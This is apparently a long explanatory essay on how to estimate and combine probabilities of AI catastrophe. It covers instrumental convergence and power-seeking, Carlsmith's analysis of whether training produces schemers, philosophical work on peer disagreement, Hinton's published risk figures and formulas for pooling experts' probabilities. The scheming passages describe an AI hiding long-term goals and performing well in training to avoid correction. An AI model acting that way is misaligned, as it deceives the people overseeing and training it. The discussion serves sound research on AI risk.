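So in a one-off choice between two acts with different expected consequences, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. For any set of desires that favours the first act, reflecting every number about the average gives an equally likely set that favours the second. This holds even if one act keeps Sia running and the other shuts her down.

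With more than two acts, Gallow finds a bias towards those that leave less to chance. Suppose one act leads to a known world and two others each lead to a coin toss between two further worlds. If the value of each world is picked at random, the average of two values is usually less extreme than a single value, so the certain act is more often the best, and also more often the worst. If the values follow a normal distribution, the certain act is best 37% of the time, compared with 33% if the three acts were equally likely to be best.

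Gallow also finds that Sia will tend to keep her present desires and to favour acts that give her more choices later. The preference for later choices comes closest to a desire for power. If ten plans are equally likely to be best and nine of them begin with improving technology, the best plan has a 90% chance of beginning that way, even though in any pair of plans each is equally likely to be the better one. Gallow accepts that the number of plans matters, but plans that leave more choices open are also less predictable, which counts against them. He has no idea which effect would be stronger in a particular decision.

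He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, technology or resources, and concludes that his results "at best weakly support" Bostrom's view that catastrophe is the default outcome. Part of the reason is that something can be useful without being worth pursuing. Most people could use a billion pounds, but few try to become billionaires, because trying takes a lot of time and usually fails.

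The result is a good reply to arguments that infer catastrophe from random desires. It is weaker evidence about real systems, because it relies on the strong assumption that how much an AI values one world is independent of how much it values any other. An AI that wanted paperclips would be indifferent between two worlds that differed only in the position of a grain of sand, but Sia, whose desires are random, would almost certainly prefer one of them. An AI with more structured goals could find resources useful far more often.

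Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals. But he says the claim may predict little, because we can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing what the agent wants. He says it predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) supports Gallow's view that the argument needs more substantive assumptions about AI systems, and suggests that technical assumptions about their architecture may matter a great deal.

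### What training selects for

Yudkowsky and Soares write in their online supplement that an AI would pursue something other than what it was trained for because "there are many ways to perform well in training." In later discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay, a critic of this answer pointed to an experiment in which Langosco and colleagues trained an AI to collect a coin in a simple video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the AI learned to go right instead of to find the coin. But placing the coin elsewhere in a couple of per cent of the training games was enough to correct this. Countless other strategies also fitted the new games, and training didn't select them.

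The same critic noted that AI assistants follow instructions in other languages even when they were taught to do so with examples in English. These cases are good evidence against picturing training as a random draw from everything that fits the data, but weaker evidence about scheming. The game-playing AI was far too simple to scheme, and a schemer that understood its situation would collect the coin wherever it was.

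Gyges adds that developers train AI largely on human writing and start from systems they already have, so the minds they produce are a small and unusual subset of possible minds. That makes wholly alien goals less likely. But human behaviour also includes deception. One commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay observed that job applicants and politicians often misrepresent their motives when others are choosing among them.

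Carlsmith identifies pressures for and against scheming. Before a system understands that it is in training, it loses reward whenever a long-term goal leads it to sacrifice its current score, which should weaken such goals. Scheming also takes extra reasoning, which may hurt performance. But training on long, ambitious tasks may encourage long-term goals, and a system that acquired such a goal early might keep it even if training would otherwise have favoured a different one.

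The strength of these pressures matters more than the number of possible goals. Carlsmith imagines 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every other goal, and points out that if each step of training can at least halve the remaining possibilities, 100 steps could overcome that ratio. A large training run may have more than a million steps. But extra steps make no difference if schemers and non-schemers score equally well and training has no other tendency to favour one of them.

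If training favours non-schemers by a total factor of 2⁹⁵, the odds are still 32 to 1 in favour of a schemer, a probability of 97%. If the factor is 2¹⁰⁵, the probability is 3%. The probability therefore depends on how strongly training selects against dangerous goals, which can't be learned by counting goals. Counting can show how strong that selection would have to be, and it can be a reason to take dangerous goals seriously.

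## When someone equally qualified disagrees

Carlsmith put the probability of scheming at about 25%, while Belrose and Pope put it at 0.1% or less. Their definitions differ a little, but not enough to explain the gap. Both sides know the field and have read each other's arguments, so neither can assume that the other has missed something obvious. Philosophers call this peer disagreement, which means disagreement between people who are equally well informed and equally likely to judge the question correctly. They dispute how far each side should move toward the other's view.

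### The restaurant bill

Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines five friends splitting a restaurant bill evenly after adding a 20% tip. One does the sum in her head and gets $43 each, but another gets $45. They have done this many times, and when they differed, each was right equally often. Neither is tired, has drunk more than the other, or feels more or less sure than usual. Christensen thinks each should now regard $43 and $45 as about equally likely.

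The first diner can't use her own answer of $43 as evidence that her friend made a mistake, because her friend could use $45 in the same way. Christensen compares them to two people whose identical, equally reliable watches show 4:10 and 4:20. Neither person has reason to trust a watch more just because they are wearing it.

If the friend had said $450, which is more than the whole bill, the first diner could stay with $43. Christensen's reason is that the friend has evidently not checked that a share is smaller than the total, rather than that the first diner is sure enough. That check is far more reliable than mental arithmetic.

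He supports this with a lottery of a million tickets, in which the holder adds three numbers on the ticket and compares the sum with the winning number. I am 99.9999% confident that my friend's ticket has lost, and when I add the numbers, the sum doesn't match. My friend adds them and announces a win. If I can rule out a joke, my confidence should fall a long way, because we used the same method and either of us could have slipped. High confidence alone therefore doesn't justify holding firm when an equally qualified person disagrees, whether it is Yampolskiy's 99.99% or LeCun's "zero concerns".

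### Elga's equal weight view

Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, gives the general rule behind such cases, which he calls the equal weight view. When you learn that an adviser disagrees with you, your credence that you are right should equal your prior credence that you would be right, conditional on what you have learned about the circumstances of the disagreement. Those circumstances might include, for example, that the day was hot and the adviser can't think straight in hot weather. Your prior credence is the one from before you thought the question through and learned the adviser's answer. If you did that years ago, you set your reasoning aside and ask whom you would otherwise expect to be right.

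On Elga's equal weight view, you count someone as a peer if you think the two of you would be equally likely to be mistaken if you disagreed. Intelligence and knowledge matter only as evidence of that. When the opinions are probabilities, people usually take equal weight to mean splitting the difference, so an atheist who gives God's existence a probability of 0.1 and an agnostic who gives it 0.5 would both move to 0.3. Elga warns that his view doesn't always amount to averaging, and choosing a formula for combining probabilities is a separate problem.

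The rule depends on judging whether someone is a peer without relying on the disputed reasoning. Otherwise, anyone could dismiss any critic by saying the critic had reached the wrong answer.

Elga's main argument is about two friends who watch many horse races, often disagree about which horse won, and never learn the results. If one friend is entitled to be 70% confident that she is right each time they disagree, then after 100 disagreements she should expect to have been right about 70 times and conclude that she is the better judge. But she has learned only that they often disagree, which is no evidence about who is better.

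### When one of them has reasoned well

On a steadfast view, a person may sometimes keep their opinion, or most of it, after learning that a peer disagrees. *Persistent disagreement* gives the example of two palaeontologists, Jack and Jill, who disagree about the Neanderthals. Jack thinks Jill is generally as good as he is, but he takes their disagreement as reason enough to conclude that she is wrong this time, even though he can't point to a flaw in her reasoning. Jill can say the same about Jack. If Jack's only reason for keeping his opinion is that it is his own, the horse-race examples count against him. A better reason would be that he has in fact judged the evidence correctly and Jill hasn't.

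Thomas Kelly once defended a steadfast view of that second kind, and later replaced it with a compromise. In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* (2010), he describes two people who share a large body of evidence that supports a credence of 0.2 in some hypothesis. One judges it correctly and says 0.2, while the other badly misjudges it and says 0.8. If they split the difference, both move to 0.5, and they would do so whatever the evidence supported. Kelly objects that they still have the original evidence after they meet, along with the facts about what each of them concluded from it, and a reasonable credence has to reflect all of it. He calls this the total evidence view. Here it would put the reasonable credence somewhere between 0.2 and 0.5, but it gives no formula for the exact figure.

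In another of Kelly's cases, the evidence supports a probability of 0.3, but one person says 0.7 and the other 0.9. If they split the difference, they both reach 0.8, which is reasonable on the equal weight view. Kelly finds it implausible that two people who have both misread the evidence could make 0.8 reasonable just by averaging their estimates.

But he doesn't think good reasoners can ignore everyone else. Suppose a mathematician proves a famous conjecture and shows the proof to several colleagues, who separately declare it unsound. Even though the proof is correct, the mathematician should become less confident, because people can't always tell when they have reasoned well. The more peers reach their conclusions independently, the more their opinions count relative to the original evidence.

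The obvious objection to the total evidence view is that it's hard to apply. The person who has misjudged the evidence usually feels as sure as the one who hasn't, so telling whoever reasoned well to adjust less will encourage both to keep their original estimates. Kelly's account still seems right about what the evidence supports, but the equal weight view is more useful to someone who can't check which of the two made the mistake.

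On both views, a third party who knows only that two equally well-informed people say 0.2 and 0.8 can reasonably settle on 0.5. A newspaper reader who has seen two experts' p(doom) figures and none of the reasoning is in much the same position, if the two experts are equally well informed. A reader who has studied the arguments has evidence of their own, and on Kelly's view they shouldn't set it aside.

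### Whether the same evidence permits different credences

In the disagreements discussed so far, at least one party has made a mistake. That follows from the uniqueness thesis, which holds that any body of evidence supports exactly one credence in a given statement. Kelly thinks the thesis is false and that the equal weight view depends on it. Suppose one person has a credence of 0.7 and another has a slightly lower one, and each already accepts that the other's credence is a reasonable response to their shared evidence. It's hard to see why meeting should oblige either of them to change their credence.

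Few Bayesians believe in a single correct prior, and subjective Bayesians allow any coherent one. The two readers who began at 1% and 50% were still 65 points apart after agreeing about the Hugging Face hack. If subjective Bayesians are right, that gap is not evidence that either of them made a mistake.

Christensen argues that this tolerant attitude is unstable. Two doctors examine a seriously ill patient whose symptoms fit two theories. Theory A is simpler, and theory B fits the data a little better. One doctor gives A 65% and the other gives it 35%. If A is true, the treatment most likely to save the patient is excruciatingly painful. The first doctor can hardly say that her colleague's 35% is as well supported as her 65%, and then order the painful treatment because she happens to hold the higher figure. She should either think that her colleague has weighed the evidence badly or move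 her estimate towards his.

Permissiveness, the view that the same evidence can rationally support different probabilities, is plausible for small differences, such as 70% against 65%. It helps less when one person says 1% and another says 90%. Someone at 90% who grants that 1% is equally rational has conceded that the evidence doesn't favour their figure over a far lower one, and so can give others little reason to adopt it.

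### Whether the equal weight view defeats itself

Many able philosophers reject the equal weight view. *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* points out that the view's supporters can't stop counting these critics as peers merely because they disagree, since Elga's independence condition rules that out. So anyone who follows the view has to become less confident of it.

Christensen accepts that conciliationism, the family of views on which peers who disagree should move towards each other, applies to disagreement about itself. In an interview with 3:16 AM, he said he was "significantly less confident" in it than he would be if all the excellent epistemologists endorsed it, and joked that he was probably still a bit more confident than it permits. Bogardus (2009) tries to avoid this concession by distinguishing knowledge by direct acquaintance from knowledge based on reports. But critics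 may also feel that they simply see the truth. *More Hope for Conciliationism* holds that a conciliatory view probably follows if evidence of our own fallibility should affect our beliefs at all.

The objection gives supporters of the equal weight view a reason to doubt it, but doesn't show that it is false. A financial adviser who tells clients not to rely on any one adviser can be giving good advice, even though it applies to their own advice too. Someone who is only half persuaded by the equal weight view still has a reason to move part of the way towards a peer's opinion.

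### Deep disagreement

If the equal weight view applied to every controversy, it would seem to require people to give up nearly all their political and philosophical opinions, because clever and well-informed people disagree about them. Elga replies that people seldom regard their opponents in such controversies as peers.

Elga's example is Ann and Beth, friends at opposite ends of the political spectrum who disagree about whether abortion is permissible. They have also discussed related questions, such as whether people have souls and whether doctors may withhold treatment from certain terminally ill infants. Ann thinks Beth was wrong about most of these, so she expects Beth to be wrong about abortion too. Elga's condition allows this expectation because Ann reached it without using her reasoning about abortion itself.

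Elga argues that Ann can't set aside the whole cluster of questions and then ask whether Beth is a peer about all of them together, because too little of Ann's outlook would be left to answer that. Beth may be excellent at mathematics, but Ann's opinion on whether mathematical skill predicts good moral judgement also depends on her own ethics. The equal weight view therefore doesn't determine whether Ann should revise her views. If they disagreed only about abortion and a few closely related questions, Ann might well regard Beth as a peer and would then have to move toward Beth's view.

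People who disagree about AI catastrophe often disagree about much else, and forecasting researchers have found this pattern among their participants. Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 90% will probably think that intelligence brings power and that training can easily produce dangerous goals. Someone who puts it at 1% may reject both claims and also expect developers to notice problems in time. Each can then discount the other's estimate because they think the other is wrong about these related questions.

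In Marginal Revolution's *What does Geoffrey Hinton believe about AGI existential risk?* (2023), Cowen trusted Hinton less about the risk because Hinton held that neither humans nor AIs should be understood as conscious, which Cowen thought was plainly wrong about humans. Hinton seemed to rest his case for the danger partly on there being no fundamental difference between humans and AIs. Consciousness and extinction are different subjects, but if Hinton's argument did connect them, Cowen was entitled to treat a mistake about the first as a reason to doubt Hinton's view of the second.

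Elga's reply removes the case for meeting in the middle, but doesn't give either side a reason to be confident. If Ann has no neutral ground for calling Beth a peer, she also has none for calling herself the better judge. People in that position have to argue about the connected questions, where they may find evidence that both accept. Carlsmith and his critics agree on much of how neural networks work, so their disagreement is closer to the milder kind, in which each should give the other's opinion real weight.

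### Which skill makes someone a peer about catastrophe

Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. LeCun did postdoctoral work in Hinton's group, and Bengio later worked with LeCun at Bell Labs. By the usual measures they are peers, yet Hinton has put the risk above 50%, Bengio gave about 20% in 2023, and LeCun has no concerns about extinction.

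The three pioneers are certainly peers at building neural networks. *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers* asks whether this skill carries over to predicting what superhuman AI would do. The three deserve credit for backing neural networks when most researchers preferred systems that manipulated symbols, and for persisting when progress was slow. But they were drawn to neural networks because of their resemblance to the brain, which may have little to do with why the networks succeeded. Like nearly everyone else, they also failed to predict how quickly AI would advance around 2020. The essay concludes that the pioneers' opinions deserve more weight than most people's, but that no individual's opinion should count for as much here as it would in fields with real experts, such as climate forecasting.

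Good forecasters have shown that they can sensibly estimate the probability that something will happen within a few months or years. Specialists in AI safety know the arguments about catastrophe best and have tried to solve the problems. But people who already find those arguments persuasive are more likely to choose that career, so agreement among the specialists is weaker evidence than it looks. Researchers who build AI know the systems well but may have a financial reason to think them safe.

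In the restaurant example, the friends' record of working out past bills shows that they are peers. Nobody has such a record for AI catastrophe. A listener can still judge people on parts of the question. They might trust neural network researchers about what training does, forecasters about how often confident predictions fail, and safety specialists about whether a proposed safeguard has known weaknesses. This is more defensible than calling them all peers about catastrophe as a whole. Elga's view allows this, since two people can be peers in arithmetic but not in ethics.

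People with different experience also have different evidence. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* answers a philosophy blogger who multiplied five probabilities to get a 2.6% chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI. The reply notes that the blogger is far more confident of survival than many people he respects, including Scott Alexander. It suggests that by his own standards he should be closer to the philosopher Toby Ord, who has put the risk at 10%, than to the average thinker. It also says that Yudkowsky and Soares became so pessimistic because they spent years looking for solutions and found none, which is experience the blogger doesn't have.

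If so, they and the blogger aren't strictly peers, because they don't have the same evidence. Years of failed attempts by capable people are a reason for an outsider to raise their estimate. That reason is stronger if others who spent as long on the problem became equally pessimistic, but Christiano, for one, did not.

### Hinton's two figures

Hinton is unusually clear about how he allows for disagreement. In June 2024, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a recording of a question-and-answer session with him. About 38 minutes in, he said that he actually thinks the risk is above 50%, but doesn't usually say so because other people think it is lower. He gave 10 to 20% as a plausible figure that "takes into account the opinions of everybody I know".

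Hinton's first figure is an independent impression, the credence he would hold if he gave no weight to other people's conclusions. His second is an all-things-considered credence, which does give them weight. Because the two measure different things, he can hold both without contradicting himself.

He didn't say how he got from one to the other, but the size of the drop gives some idea of how much he deferred. Suppose his independent impression was 50% and the people he knows averaged 5%, the median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. A final estimate of 20% would then mean he gave his own opinion a third of the weight, as if he were one of three peers. An estimate of 10% would mean he gave it a ninth, as if he were one of nine. If his impression was well above 50%, he gave it even less weight.

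People who quote Hinton usually give only one of his figures. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes him as saying "more than 50 percent." It accurately introduces this as his personal estimate, but omits the much lower figure he immediately gave as more plausible once other opinions were taken into account.

News reports tend to make the opposite omission. In December 2024, The Guardian's *‘Godfather of AI’ shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity* reported Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance of human extinction within three decades, and The Conversation has used the same figure. Hinton had already given that range in June, although the Guardian headline suggests that he had become more worried. Readers of such reports will naturally assume that a Nobel laureate reached the estimate from the evidence alone, when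 he based it partly on his acquaintances' conclusions. TechSpot quotes him giving the same range for AI taking over and calling it "just a wild guess".

The difference between an independent impression and an estimate that already defers to others matters most when averaging estimates. Suppose one researcher's independent impression is 60% and two colleagues' are 5% each, for an average of 23.3%. If the first researcher defers to the other two and publishes 23.3%, while they still publish 5%, the average of the published figures is 11.1%. The colleagues' opinions have been counted twice, once in the first researcher's figure and again in their own, so the first researcher's impression gets a ninth of the weight instead of a third.

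If all three had deferred in the same way, each would publish 23.3% and the average would be correct, but a reader could mistake the three matching figures for independent findings. Kelly's point that a crowd of peers can outweigh the original evidence applies only when the peers formed their opinions separately.

To combine opinions properly, a listener needs independent impressions, meaning estimates people form without deferring to others. These are hard to find because few people publish both their independent estimate and the one they reach after considering others' views, or say which they are giving. Even careful people may be unable to separate the two. Carlsmith, for example, suspected that his view of scheming partly reflected deference to the people around him. Someone deciding how much Hinton's own reading of the evidence should worry them should start from his figure above 50%,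 while someone who wants to know what he would bet on should use his lower one.

### A newcomer's response

The mathematician Gowers has no special knowledge of AI risk, but he read the arguments about it instead of settling on a midpoint. He is still too uncertain to urge his readers to adopt any particular view.

Gowers describes a debate as a series of layers. The first contains the arguments people think of first, the second contains the standard replies, the third the replies to those, and so on. He says that until recently his reasons for doubting the risk came from the first layer. In January 2025 he recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky, in which his main argument was that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill everyone. The recording was never released. Gowers thinks this was probably because he had offered little beyond first-layer arguments, though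 there were also problems with the sound.

Looking at the layers partly avoids the problem of deep disagreement. A listener can often tell that one person has answered the other's best-known objection, but not vice versa, without first deciding who is right about catastrophe. Gowers could see that he and Yudkowsky weren't peers on this question, whatever their general ability. The test is less useful when both people have followed the argument a long way. It can also mislead, since an experienced astrologer knows the standard replies to most objections to astrology.

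Gowers also admits that he avoided the subject. He feared that if he came to believe in, say, a 30% chance of extinction within five years, he couldn't look his young grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce the risk. This avoidance is a reason to discount his earlier lack of concern, and it meets Elga's independence condition because it has nothing to do with whether the arguments for catastrophe are sound. Someone in his position would have good grounds to move towards the worried side before reading its arguments. How far to move would still depend on how reliable the worried people are, and Gowers had no record from which to judge that.

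## Formulas for combining experts' probabilities

A listener who has decided whose opinions to take seriously still needs a pooling rule, a formula that combines several probabilities into one. The choice of rule matters a great deal. If one expert puts the probability of AI catastrophe at 1% and another puts it at 90%, three standard rules give 45.5%, 23% and 8%.

### Three rules and the median

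Linear pooling takes the arithmetic mean, which is 45.5%.

Geometric pooling takes the geometric mean of the experts' probabilities for each outcome, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For a yes-or-no question, this is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds. The experts' probabilities of 1% and 90% are odds of 1 to 99 and 9 to 1. Multiplying these odds gives 1/11, whose square root is about 0.30. Odds of 0.30 to 1 are a probability of 23%.

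Multiplicative pooling leaves out the square root, so the odds stay at 1 to 11, a probability of 1/12, or about 8%. In this simple form, the rule assumes that both experts started from an even prior and then found separate evidence.

All three rules allow unequal weights. Elkin and Pettigrew (2025), in *Opinion Pooling*, imagine three epidemiologists who put the chance that polio will be eradicated by 2030 at 20%, 60% and 70%. With equal weights the average is 50%, but it drops to 46% if the third, who doesn't work on polio, gets half as much weight as each of the others.

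The rules differ most when somebody is nearly certain:

| Rule | 1% and 90% | One in a million and 90% | 1% and 99.9999% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 45.5% | 45.0% | 50.5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 23% | 0.3% | 99.0% |
| Multiplying odds, even prior | 8% | 0.0009% | 99.99% |

If one of two experts lowers their estimate from 1% to one in a million, the arithmetic mean hardly changes, because 1% was already close to zero. But that expert's odds become about 10,000 times longer, so the geometric mean of the two experts' odds falls by a factor of about 100.

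When most estimates are low, the arithmetic mean depends mainly on the highest one. If nine experts say 0.1% and a tenth says 50%, the mean is 5.1%, nearly all of it due to the tenth expert. The geometric mean of the odds gives 0.2%. It responds most to whoever is closest to certainty in either direction, which is reasonable if that person has overwhelming evidence. But people can also name a tiny number without any evidence, and every zero they add gives them more influence. One expert in ten can move the arithmetic mean by at most ten percentage points.

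The median is the middle figure when the estimates are in order. For those ten experts it is 0.1%, and it would stay there if the one at 50% switched to 99%. The median resists exaggeration well, but it doesn't reflect how strongly a minority disagrees. With only two experts, it is the midpoint between their estimates. The medians for a set of outcomes needn't add up to 100%. If three experts each give 80% to a different one of three outcomes and 10% to the other two, the median for every outcome is 10%, for a total of 30%.

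### Why no rule has every desirable property

Statisticians and philosophers usually judge pooling rules by listing properties that a good rule should have. One is that dividing a question more finely shouldn't change the answer. Suppose two experts both put AI catastrophe at 10%, but one gives 9% to extinction and 1% to a permanent loss of control that people survive, while the other gives 1% and 9%. The arithmetic mean is 5% for each kind of catastrophe and 10% for both together. Geometric pooling also gives 10% if we ask only about catastrophe. If we ask about the two kinds separately, it gives 3% to each and 90% to neither. These add up to only 96%, so they have to be rescaled, and the probability of catastrophe becomes about 6%, even though both experts put it at 10%.

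Multiplication also depends on the partition. In *Updating on the Credences of Others*, Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016) give the example of someone who has no idea when Bob's birthday is and hears from Alice that it is either 8 or 9 April, with equal probability. If the only options are "8 April" and "not 8 April", Alice's 50% counts as no information, and the listener's probability for 8 April stays at 1 in 365. Multiplying the probabilities for each day of the year instead gives 50%, which is plainly right.

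A second property is preserving unanimity, which means that if the experts agree on every probability, the group's probabilities match theirs. Linear and geometric pooling both do this, but multiplication turns two estimates of 90% into 98.8%.

The third property, external Bayesianity, is that when everyone learns the same evidence, pooling the experts' opinions and then updating should give the same result as updating each opinion and then pooling. Suppose both experts agree that the Hugging Face hack is twice as probable if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. The expert at 1% moves to 2% and the one at 90% moves to 94.7%, for an arithmetic mean of 48%. Averaging first gives 45.5%, which updates to 63%. The geometric mean of the odds gives 38% in either order. Multiplying gives 15% if we pool first and 27% if we update first, because updating first counts the hack once for each expert.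 Multiplication has this property only for evidence that simply rules out some of the possibilities the experts were judging.

No rule has all three properties unless it gives one person all the weight. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, set out the main theorem, which János Aczél and Carl Wagner, and separately Kevin McConway, proved around 1980. With three or more possible outcomes, linear pooling is the only rule that preserves unanimity and makes the group's probability for an event depend only on the members' probabilities for that event. Roughly, the reason is that the probability of "extinction or loss of control" is the sum of the two separate probabilities. A rule that pools each event separately must preserve that sum whatever probabilities the experts give, and only a weighted sum does. Preserving unanimity then requires the weights to add up to 1. But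 Albert Madansky had shown in 1964 that linear pooling is externally Bayesian only if one person has all the weight.

In 1986 the statisticians Christian Genest and James Zidek published a survey of results like this, which *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* (2013) calls an excellent overview. According to *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015), Genest also proved that an externally Bayesian rule must be geometric if the pooled figure for each possibility depends only on that possibility and the experts' figures for it.

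An impossibility theorem matters less if one of the properties it requires isn't worth having, and external Bayesianity is open to doubt. Elkin and Pettigrew describe two equally expert racegoers, Daniel and Fang. Daniel thinks a horse called Sugar probably won yesterday, and Fang thinks she probably lost. When they learn that she won, Daniel has the better record, so his opinion about today's race should arguably count for more, but external Bayesianity requires the weights to stay the same.

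The same reasoning explains the gap between 48% and 63%. If the hack had a 20% chance in a world headed for catastrophe and 10% otherwise, the expert at 90% expected it with probability 19% and the other expert with probability 10.1%. Changing the weights in that proportion gives the more worried expert 65% of the total, and the weighted average of their updated estimates is 63%. *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024) likewise finds external Bayesianity unappealing when people start from different priors, and proposes a weaker condition that linear pooling can meet. So a listener can defend averaging only if the weights change as events favour one expert over the other.

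### Other people's credences as evidence

Easwaran and colleagues instead treat another person's credence as evidence. That credence is a fact about the world, so a listener can update on it by Bayes' rule. Strictly, this requires the listener to know how probable each possible report would be if catastrophe were coming and if it weren't, and hardly anyone knows that.

They therefore suggest multiplying the odds as a shortcut. This gives the correct Bayesian answer if a colleague's chance of reporting a credence of q is proportional to q when the statement is true and to 1 − q when it is false, and if colleagues' reports are independent given whether the statement is true. Christensen's example of two doctors shows why this can be better than averaging. One is 97% confident that a dose is correct, and a colleague who worked it out independently is 96% confident. Averaging would lower the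 first doctor's confidence to 96.5%, even though the colleague has just confirmed the answer, while multiplying the odds would raise it to 99.9%.

The shortcut works less well for AI catastrophe because it treats 50% as the neutral report. A listener at 5% who hears a colleague say 10% would fall to 0.6%, as if the colleague had offered reassurance. But if both started at 5%, the colleague's 10% is a sign of alarming evidence. The general rule, which Dietrich and List also give, allows for this by dividing each expert's odds by the odds they started from:

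pooled odds = prior odds × (first expert's odds ÷ prior odds) × (second expert's odds ÷ prior odds)

The pooled probability for the experts at 1% and 90% then depends heavily on the prior they shared. With a prior of 50%, it is 8%. With a prior of 5%, it is 63%. If both started at 1%, it is 90%, because the expert still at 1% has found no evidence to change that estimate and the other has found strong evidence for a higher one. If both started at 90%, it is 1%.

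Published estimates of AI catastrophe almost never include the prior behind them. Dietrich and List suggest a uniform prior for people who share no background information. They appeal to the principle of indifference, though they acknowledge its well-known problems. The experts in this debate share a lot of background information, so a uniform prior is hard to justify.

Dietrich and List conclude that the right rule depends on what the experts know and what the pooled figure is for. They recommend multiplication when each expert has private information, and geometric pooling when all have the same information but interpret it differently. They think linear pooling can be justified as a fair way to represent a group but not as a way to find the truth. That last judgment is too strong, because in some situations Bayes' rule requires averaging.

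### When the average is the Bayesian answer

Suppose a clinic sends a patient two reports. One gives a 1% chance of a serious disease and the other 90%.

If the clinic has mixed up its files, one report belongs to somebody else. With no evidence about which one, each report has a 50% chance of being the patient's, so the patient's probability of having the disease is ½ × 1% + ½ × 90%, or 45.5%. Changing the 1% to one in a million should barely alter this, since there is still a 50% chance that the 90% report is the patient's.

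If both reports come from independent tests of the same patient, averaging them is a mistake. The patient should combine the evidence by multiplying, which requires knowing how common the disease is. If the base rate is 5% and both reports already include it, the combined probability is 63%.

In a third situation, two radiologists have read the same scan and disagree. Multiplying would count the scan twice, but neither radiologist is repeating someone else's judgment. Geometric pooling is defensible here, although a full Bayesian answer would depend on the kinds of mistake each radiologist tends to make. Baccelli and Stewart, in *Support for geometric pooling*, find conditions under which geometric pooling matches the Bayesian answer, and describe those conditions as restrictive.

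An equal-weight average follows from Bayesian reasoning when a listener who has heard both experts thinks that one of them has the right figure, that each is equally likely to be that one, and that the other's figure would then add no information. A listener might see the dispute about AI this way if they are evenly split between one general picture of how AI works, under which catastrophe is very likely, and another, under which it is very unlikely. But each expert's number must then be the probability of catastrophe under one picture only. If the expert at 1% has already allowed for the chance that the pessimists are right, averaging counts that chance twice.

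An extreme estimate can also be evidence about how reliable the expert is. Someone who puts the risk of an unprecedented event at one in a million may well be overconfident, and a listener who thinks so should no longer consider the two experts equally likely to be right.

Averaging is also nearly right when experts have seen separate samples of the same size. Pettigrew and Weisberg (2024), in *Updating on the evidence of others*, discuss two people who start with a uniform prior over a coin's bias and toss it in private. If each reports only a probability of heads on the next toss, the correct combination is very close to the midpoint when both have tossed it many times. For example, by the rule of succession, someone who got no heads in 100 tosses would say 1/102, or 1%, and someone who got 91 heads would say 92/102, or 90%. Together they have 91 heads in 200 tosses, which gives 92/202,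 or 45.5%. However, anyone who saw those two results would doubt that both people had tossed the same coin, so a wide disagreement is evidence against the assumption that makes the average correct.

If the two people instead report how their credence is spread over every possible bias of the coin, multiplication is the correct rule. In Pettigrew and Weisberg's example, one person sees 5 heads in 20 tosses and the other sees 15 in 20. Multiplying their distributions gives the same result as seeing 20 heads in 40 tosses, with most of the credence on a roughly fair coin. Averaging puts most of the credence near biases of one quarter and three quarters, which the combined evidence gives little support.

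### Ten experts who share their sources

Ten experts who all began with a credence of 5% in AI catastrophe now say 10%. Each has moved as far as evidence about twice as probable under catastrophe would justify. What the listener should conclude depends on how many separate pieces of evidence there are:

| Where the ten experts got their evidence | Pooled probability |
|---|---|
| All ten read the same report | 10% |
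| Five read one report and five read another | 19% |
| Each found independent evidence | 99% |

The experts give the same figures in all three cases, so the listener can't tell from the figures alone which row applies. Conversation between the experts makes this problem worse. In an example from Easwaran and colleagues, one person has a credence of 0.8 and two others have 0.6 each. Multiplying all three odds gives 0.90. If the two others first update on each other, and the first person then multiplies in both of their new odds, the result is 0.95, because their original opinions are counted twice.

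Averaging doesn't inflate confidence in this way, but shared sources still make an average less reliable than it looks. If n equally accurate experts make errors that have a correlation of r with one another, their average is as accurate as that of

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent experts. With a correlation of 0.5, ten experts are worth 1.8, and even a thousand are worth slightly less than two. People who work on AI risk have often read the same few books and talked to the same colleagues, so a high correlation is plausible, though nobody has measured it.

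Averaging experts' probabilities gives a biased result when people's views affect whether they enter the field. Suppose that among 100 equally well-informed people, half put the probability of AI catastrophe at 2% and half at 30%, for an average of 16%. If 40% of the more worried half and 10% of the others go into AI safety, the field will have 20 members at 30% and 5 at 2%. Their average is 24%, and surveying more people from the field won't bring it closer to 16%.

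### "Dissolving AI Risk"

*'Dissolving' AI Risk*, a 2022 essay entered in the Future Fund's contest, used a pooling rule to argue for a much lower estimate than most people in the field had given. It assumes that somebody builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks, and estimates the risk that the AGI escapes human control and causes a catastrophe.

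The essay adapts Carlsmith's chain of six premises. In an online survey, 42 people gave a probability for each step, and multiplying the average answers gives 18.7%. According to the essay, this ignores how much the answers vary. It instead multiplies six individual answers, one drawn at random for each step, and repeats this 5,000 times. The geometric mean of the odds from these runs corresponds to a probability of 1.6%, the essay's headline figure. About half of the runs come out below 3%, while about 5% come out at 50% or more.

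The results bunch at the low end because one low answer is enough to make a product small. If five steps get 60% and one gets 10%, the product is below 1%, and no step can exceed 100% to compensate. The essay concludes that "means are misleading", giving the example of a shop that would sell no trousers if it cut them for the average number of legs, which is slightly below two. It recommends preparing separately for a low-risk world and a high-risk world, and spending more on finding out which one we live in.

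The main objection to using the geometric mean of odds is that someone who has to act needs the expected probability, which is the arithmetic mean. Suppose a fair coin decides whether we draw from an urn with 1 red ball in 100 or one with 49 in 100. The probability of red is 25%. The geometric mean of the odds gives 9%, and anyone who used it would turn down a bet that wins £80 on red and loses £20 otherwise, even though the bet gains £5 on average. According to the essay, the simple average of its simulated risks is "perhaps around 15%", although one reply put it at 9.65%. Either figure is several times the essay's headline estimate.

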